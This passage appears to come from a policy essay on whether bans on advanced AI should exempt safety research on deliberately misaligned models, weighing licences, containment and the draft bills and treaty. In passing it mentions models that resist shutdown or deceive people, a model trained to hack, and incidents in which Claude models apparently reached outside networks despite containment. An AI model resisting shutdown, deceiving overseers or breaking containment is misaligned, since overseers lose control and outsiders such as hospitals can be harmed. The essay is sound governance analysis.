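Lawmakers would then have to decide who qualifies. Drug and pathogen laws favour established institutions, but many AI safety researchers are students or on short fellowships, including some who worked on *Homeopathic Learning*. Lawmakers could sensibly follow the 2025 fentanyl law, which lets one responsible scientist name the colleagues who will work under the same licence.

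The reviewers would need to understand the experiment, and many of the people with that expertise work for AI companies. A company's staff shouldn't judge a competitor's unpublished research, so the government would need its own experts or academics without a financial interest. The reviewers would have to see the whole training mixture. They couldn't approve each training run separately, because projects like Balcells Obeso and colleagues' depend on many attempts, and even the 38 days that drug law nominally allows for a review would be far too long for a 20-minute run. It would make more sense to approve a programme of experiments, with limits on the models, traits and tools it may use.

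Containment should depend on what the model can do. A small model that only writes text needs little more than a password and a computer without outside access. A model that can hack needs a network that someone other than the experimenters has tested, and a person or program that can stop it. The four Claude incidents suggest that the government should check for itself whether there is an outside connection, since everyone involved had apparently relied on a false statement that there was none.

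Good records would help find accidents that the researchers missed. Anthropic's first report covered three incidents, and a later review found a fourth in transcripts the original search had overlooked, according to *Deviant Machines*. A licence could require a laboratory to keep its logs for several years and let an outside inspector search them.

Limits on publication are the licence condition most open to legal challenge. Letting officials veto a paper would raise the same constitutional objections as the old encryption rules, so a licence would be legally safer if it restricted the release of model weights and harmful training data but not the publication of findings. Other scientists could still learn that a defence fails. Some would need the weights to check the result, and the licence could allow them copies if they accepted the same conditions.

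Of the conditions the law could place on these experiments, a requirement to destroy the model afterward is the least worth relying on. American drug laboratories must make unwanted drugs "non-retrievable", and two employees must watch when drugs are destroyed on site. Watching someone delete a model's weights would prove little, since other copies may exist. Deletion also makes it harder for anyone to repeat the experiment. A secure archive might be better for the few models that are both dangerous and scientifically valuable.

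### What do the bills and the draft agreement say?

The summaries of the American superintelligence ban list no exemption for research, yet the ban's new department would have to monitor leading models for dangerous capabilities. That monitoring would require tests, and the first summary from Sanders and Casar doesn't specify whether people outside the government could run them.

The sponsors have also described the ban inconsistently. In its September announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands, but the summary's definition of superintelligence doesn't include such abilities. Under the announcement's wording, a graduate student who taught a small model to resist being switched off would have built something the law permanently forbids. The introduced bill treats such abilities as "precursor characteristics"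 and includes deceiving humans as an example, so the university team would want a lawyer to read the bill before starting.

The bill's temporary pause on modifying the largest models would more clearly affect bigger experiments, since it probably covers the model that Anthropic turned into Hacker Opus.

The British bill's ban on automating AI research could apply to work like the study by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, in which Claude looked for weaknesses in a safety system. The published draft of the bill has no defence for safety research, so a British team that repeated the study could face life in prison if Claude chose the next attempt by itself.

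The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more permissive. Monitoring would begin at 10²² operations, about 20,000 times the size of the university team's run. The technical body could also make exceptions for "safety evaluations", even above the usual limit on training, though the United States or China could veto any exception.

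The draft also contains a list of approved AI techniques, which is narrower than a list of permitted research because it applies only to training runs above 10²² operations. Those runs may use only the listed techniques. If a safety team invented a training method that makes large models more honest, it could try the method on a small model, but the technical body would have to add the method to the list before anyone could use it in a run above the threshold. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve that run in writing.

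Another rule would affect large model organisms. The technical body could pause a monitored run if the model showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Model organisms are designed to show worrying behaviour, so the team would need an exception before it started. Further training of an existing model would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

The draft's separate restrictions on research include no explicit exemption for safety work. They would not normally cover a study of deception in a small model, but they would cover a safety researcher's discovery of a much cheaper way to train models. Researchers could ask where the boundary lies, and each country would have to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The draft includes no explicit protection from punishment for people who make these reports.

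### Should safety research be exempt?

The case for an exemption is that a ban without one would make AI less safe. Companies would keep deploying their existing models, but outsiders could no longer check whether the safety tests worked. The draft treaty also depends on this research. It suggests that governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers have built a record of success over several years, which they could hardly do if they weren't allowed to study misaligned models.

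The case against exempting such experiments is that "safety research" is easy to claim. For example, the international ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1980s, let governments license the killing of whales for science. Japan killed thousands in the Antarctic under such licences and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme then running was not "for purposes of scientific research". The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers.

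An AI company would have at least as much to gain. It could train a model far above the legal limit, claiming to evaluate its safety, and end up with a much more capable one. The research methods are also dual-use. Balcells Obeso and colleagues want autonomous agents to work on any safety question that researchers can turn into a score, and the same agents could work just as well on a score for programming ability.

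The whaling court's test would close part of this loophole. The judges asked whether the design and scale of Japan's programme were reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to discover its motives. An AI regulator could similarly ask why a safety experiment needs a model of a given size, and refuse permission if a smaller one would answer the question. But some questions need a large model. Small models are poor subjects for studying whether an AI can tell that it is being tested, for example. In those cases, the regulator would have to rely mostly on what the company told it.

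There is also a good case for leaving most of this work unlicensed. The university team's experiment is cheap and nearly impossible to detect, so a licence requirement would mainly slow down researchers who obey the law. Delays in drug research suggest that many of them would choose another subject. The remaining experts on deceptive AI might then work for the companies whose models most need checking. If the team used its model to defraud somebody, criminal law would already apply.

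That argument is convincing for models that anyone can download, but much less so for Hacker Opus or an exercise in breaking into networks. Checking beforehand that a model is cut off from outside networks is much better than punishing the company after the model has attacked a hospital. A licence for experiments on the most capable unreleased models, concerned mainly with containment, would affect few laboratories and could have prevented accidents that have already happened.

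An exemption based on published models would expand automatically as those models improved. This would usually be convenient, since researchers could study better models without asking permission. The exemption would fail if a company published a model that was dangerous to experiment on, because it would cover that model from the day of its release.
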